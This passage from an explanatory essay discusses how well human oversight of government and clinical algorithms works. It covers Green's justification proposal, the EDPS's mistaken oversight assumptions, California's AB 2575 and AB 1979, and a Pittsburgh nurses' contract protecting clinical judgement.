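Green proposes that government agencies should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. He opposes both banning all government algorithms and letting them make decisions without human oversight. Under his proposal, an agency shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or can't be trusted, even with human oversight. For any other algorithm, the agency must produce evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It must then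 publish the justification, and can't use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

Kentucky's bail law had democratic approval but lacked supporting evidence. Testing it in a few counties first might have shown legislators how often judges would override the default. To be of much use, approval would also have to cover later updates to an algorithm. ICE, for example, removed the release recommendation from its tool years after introducing the tool.

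Some of the evidence that Green asks for is hard to collect before anyone uses the tool. An agency can test an algorithm by running it without showing staff its predictions and comparing them with what happens, as the developers of the Composer sepsis tool did. But the agency needs a randomised trial, like the one in Colorado, to learn how staff will respond to the predictions. Green's rule would therefore work best if it allowed limited trials before full approval.

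A more basic objection is that the rule makes agencies justify using an algorithm but not leaving decisions to officials alone. If an agency rejects an algorithm because nobody has shown that judges can oversee it, defendants will still face the same judges, whose decisions may be inconsistent. In Green's favour, a faulty algorithm can repeat one mistake across a whole state, and agencies find it hard to withdraw a system once they depend on it. How much proof the rule should require depends on how bad the existing decisions are, which agencies often don't measure.

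### Can better design repair oversight?

The EDPS agrees with much of Green's diagnosis. It lists common assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken, including the six in this table.

| Mistaken assumption | The EDPS's example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
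| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of serious illnesses such as heart attacks |
| Automated advice doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
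| The people involved have the authority to disagree | Advisers to England's exam regulator couldn't change its 2020 grading algorithm |
| People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that their training hadn't prepared them for |

The radiology study is the strongest evidence here because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, although it involved only 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The other examples are single failures, so they show that an assumption can be false, but not how often. Unlike most overseers, the exam advisers had no power over the algorithm. Under that heading, the EDPS is mainly concerned with people who have the power but are afraid to use it. It notes that they may worry especially about overriding a recommendation that later proves correct.

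Unlike Green, the EDPS focuses on improving oversight. It recommends that systems show how confident they are, give a clear rationale for their output, and alert a person or hand over control when a case is outside their competence. For example, a welfare system could refer an application to a caseworker when the applicant's income records conflict with the income she declared. McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game gives some support to this idea, since people did best when the algorithm gave advice selectively. A clear rationale is less certain to help, because it can make wrong advice more persuasive.

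Sterz and colleagues, whose definition of oversight the EDPS draws on, set out four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and intentions that suit the role. Someone who is exhausted may fail the third condition even if she has an override button and all the facts. A case manager who wants to meet a length-of-stay target may fail the fourth. On this view, oversight often fails because these conditions weren't provided, so such failures don't prove that people can't do the job.

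In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that people have roles besides correcting errors, such as treating the person affected with dignity or slowing the process down. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to hear him even if the judge predicts no better than a formula. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to governments presenting that person as protection against a bad algorithm.

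Green could accept all these repairs and still ask for evidence that they work. Green would have an agency wait for that evidence before using the system, while the EDPS would let the agency use it in the meantime with better-designed oversight. Waiting seems right for a new tool that can lead to people being jailed, but it is harder to defend for a sepsis alert that might already be saving lives.

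### What California's AB 2575 would have done

The California Nurses Association and the state's federation of labor unions sponsored AB 2575, a California bill about health workers and AI, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Nurses in the state had already publicly described feeling bound to follow alerts they thought were wrong. The bill passed its final Assembly vote 51 to 16 on 31 August 2026.

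GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the final text of the bill, which declared it state policy that people who provide direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgement within their scope of practice, meaning the tasks that their licence allows. The text contained no separate right to override AI, although both sides described the bill as giving workers one. A nurse who lacked the authority to cancel a test or change a treatment without a doctor would probably not have gained it.

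The stronger protection was a ban on retaliation. An employer could not punish a worker "based solely on" her overriding an AI system's output, or relying on it, if she was using her professional judgement. Covering reliance made sense, since a rule that protected only overrides could have encouraged workers to reject the system's advice just to avoid punishment. A worker could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could investigate and issue a citation.

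Under the bill, the worker still had to meet the usual standard of care and follow her employer's written procedures, except any that required her to accept an AI system's output or not to override it. For example, a nurse who ignored a sepsis alert and didn't draw blood would still have to meet the standard of care, but she wouldn't have to follow a procedure that required her to accept the alert.

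- If the hospital disciplines her only because she overrode the alert, it breaks the law.
- If it disciplines her because she missed signs of sepsis that a competent nurse would have noticed, it doesn't.
- If it disciplines her for breaking a sepsis protocol, the result depends on the protocol. A rule to test everyone with certain symptoms would probably be an ordinary procedure, while a rule to test everyone the software flags looks more like an order to defer to it.

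The third situation is probably the most common, and hospitals could have reworded their protocols to stay on the right side of the line.

The ban would also have removed only part of the deviation penalty. Suppose a nurse gives a needless blood test a weight of 1 and a missed case of sepsis a weight of 4, and faces a penalty of 5. Her cut-off then falls from 20 to 10 percent, as the judge's did in the bail example. If 3 units of the penalty come from fear of her employer and 2 from fear of a lawsuit or losing her licence, removing the 3 raises her cut-off to 1/(1 + 4 + 2), or about 14 percent. She would skip more needless tests than before, but fewer than if she had nothing to fear.

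### Blaming the person who didn't override

AB 2575 also dealt with lawsuits by injured patients. Suppose a program recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a nurse doesn't notice. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to notice was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the developer's mistake and the patient's injury. If the court agreed, the developer would owe nothing.

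The bill would have prevented companies that developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from using that defence. They could still have argued that the nurse or someone else shared the fault, or shown that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as warning the hospital about the software's limits. It would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians. California already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, so the bill would have removed a second way to avoid all responsibility.

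This part of the bill addressed Green's worry that blame would fall on the least powerful person involved. It might also have improved the software, because it would have left more of the responsibility for software errors with the companies that could prevent them. A developer has less reason to fix errors if the nurse has a duty to catch them, even when she has hundreds of alerts to deal with.

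The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would also have required hospitals and clinics to list their clinical AI systems for any user who asked, and to provide summaries of each system's intended use, known risks, training data and performance. An even earlier version required a notice telling workers that they could override the output when the standard of care required it. The legislature dropped both requirements before the final vote, so the bill would have protected nurses who disagreed with an alert but would not have given them this information to help them judge whether it was wrong.

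### Nurses, hospitals and the veto

The sponsors' fact sheet, California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026), described the bill as basic safeguards for patients and workers. National Nurses United said the bill would let health workers reject unsafe AI output without fear of retaliation and make it harder for companies to avoid accountability. The nurses' case is strongest where a hospital tells nurses to use their judgement but they expect trouble if they do. Those nurses need more dependable protection than the hospital's reassurance, even if it is sincere.

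In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition told senators that providers use AI to assist care and reduce burnout, not to make care decisions. If every hospital works that way, a ban on punishing overrides should have had little effect on them. The association raised a more serious concern in *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, which described the bill as preventing a hospital from acting against a worker who overrode the system even when a patient came to harm.

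That description goes further than the final text, which let hospitals discipline workers for poor care. But the hospitals had a point that discipline for poor care would be hard to separate from discipline for overriding. When an override harms a patient, the override and the alleged poor care are the same act, so the hospital and the worker would disagree about which one was being punished.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. Azra Bihorac explains in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that he objected to the ban on retaliation because it would leave the Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. His veto message did not discuss the limit on the superseding-cause defence.

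The legislature had tried to deal with this problem by specifying in the final text that the Commissioner did not have to determine whether a worker had met the standard of care, and that a ruling on retaliation would not settle any malpractice or licensing case. But the Commissioner would still have had to work out why the employer had punished the worker, and it is difficult to judge whether a complaint about poor care is genuine without some view of the care. A panel of clinicians could have advised on the care. The stated reason for the veto is therefore a better argument for changing how the state would enforce the ban than for having no ban.

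### What AB 1979 requires

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, another bill sponsored by the California Nurses Association. The signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent professional judgement when AI informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI perform clinical tasks on its own if the law reserves those tasks for licensed people, or use AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. Like most California laws signed in 2026, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

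The April version was stricter. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), it would have required health facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, and that a licensed professional actually exercised independent judgement before approving a decision based on one. A hospital would have been in breach if a doctor accepted every recommendation without reading it. Under the signed law, that hospital may be compliant if it took reasonable steps to let the doctor disagree.

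In a floor alert opposing an earlier version of AB 1979, the California Hospital Association called the duty to "ensure" independent judgement "structurally unenforceable". It argued that the bill placed this duty on the hospital, although only the clinician could exercise the judgement. It also said the bill covered so many kinds of software, from patient-risk scores to discharge summaries, that almost any clinical work involving AI might fall under it. The association became neutral after the bill was amended (California Hospital Association, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*, 2026).

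A hospital can check whether a doctor has the chance to think about each recommendation, though it can't make her do so. It can measure how long she spends on each one and how often she catches errors planted in a test. The law doesn't list any checks like these, but "reasonable steps" could come to include them.

AB 1979 also does not replace the protections that Newsom vetoed. Medical boards can act against a physician who breaks it, and licensing boards can seek a court order where AI does work that requires a licence. But the law gives a nurse no new way to complain if her manager punishes her for an override. She could argue that the punishment shows the hospital failed to take reasonable steps, but she would need a regulator willing to take up the argument.

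### Protection through a union contract

Nurses can also negotiate AI protections directly with a hospital. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract on 26 October 2026, less than two weeks after 99 percent of them voted to authorise a strike. The contract covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners and includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, which is intended to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement, according to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that nurses in the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system had reached a tentative deal in February that also included AI safeguards for the first time.

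It makes sense to protect staffing and judgement together, because a hospital that expects software to monitor patients may be tempted to employ fewer nurses, who would then have less time to check its recommendations. According to the union, the Allegheny General contract increases staffing across the hospital's units. It also sets aside $35 million for wages to help recruit and keep nurses, which could preserve the experience that helps nurses recognise bad alerts.

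Unions usually enforce contracts through a grievance procedure that can end with an independent arbitrator. That may be quicker than a lawsuit, but an arbitrator could have trouble telling a justified override from poor care, as Newsom thought the Labor Commissioner would. A contract also helps only the people it covers, and this one expires in October 2029.

The table compares what the measures do about four things that an overseer needs.

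| Measure | Authority | Information | Time | Fear of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers must be able and authorised to override | They must be able to understand the system and its limits | Only if "support" includes it | No specific protection |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person must play a real part, unless an exception applies | No specific duty to inform the reviewer | No specific duty | No specific protection |
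| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Declared state policy, with no separate right to override | Dropped before the final vote | No specific duty | Ban on punishment based solely on an override or on reliance |
| AB 1979 | Reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific protection |
| Allegheny General contract | Protection for clinical judgement | Not among the announced terms | More staff and protected ratios | Not among the announced terms |

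These laws mainly address the authority to override, which many of the people in these cases already had on paper. They lacked other things, such as a manager who wouldn't hold an override against them. Only the vetoed bill addressed that directly.

Time gets even less attention, perhaps because it costs the most. A legal right to override doesn't give a nurse time to check dozens of false alarms. A hospital has to hire more nurses or turn off some alerts to provide that time.
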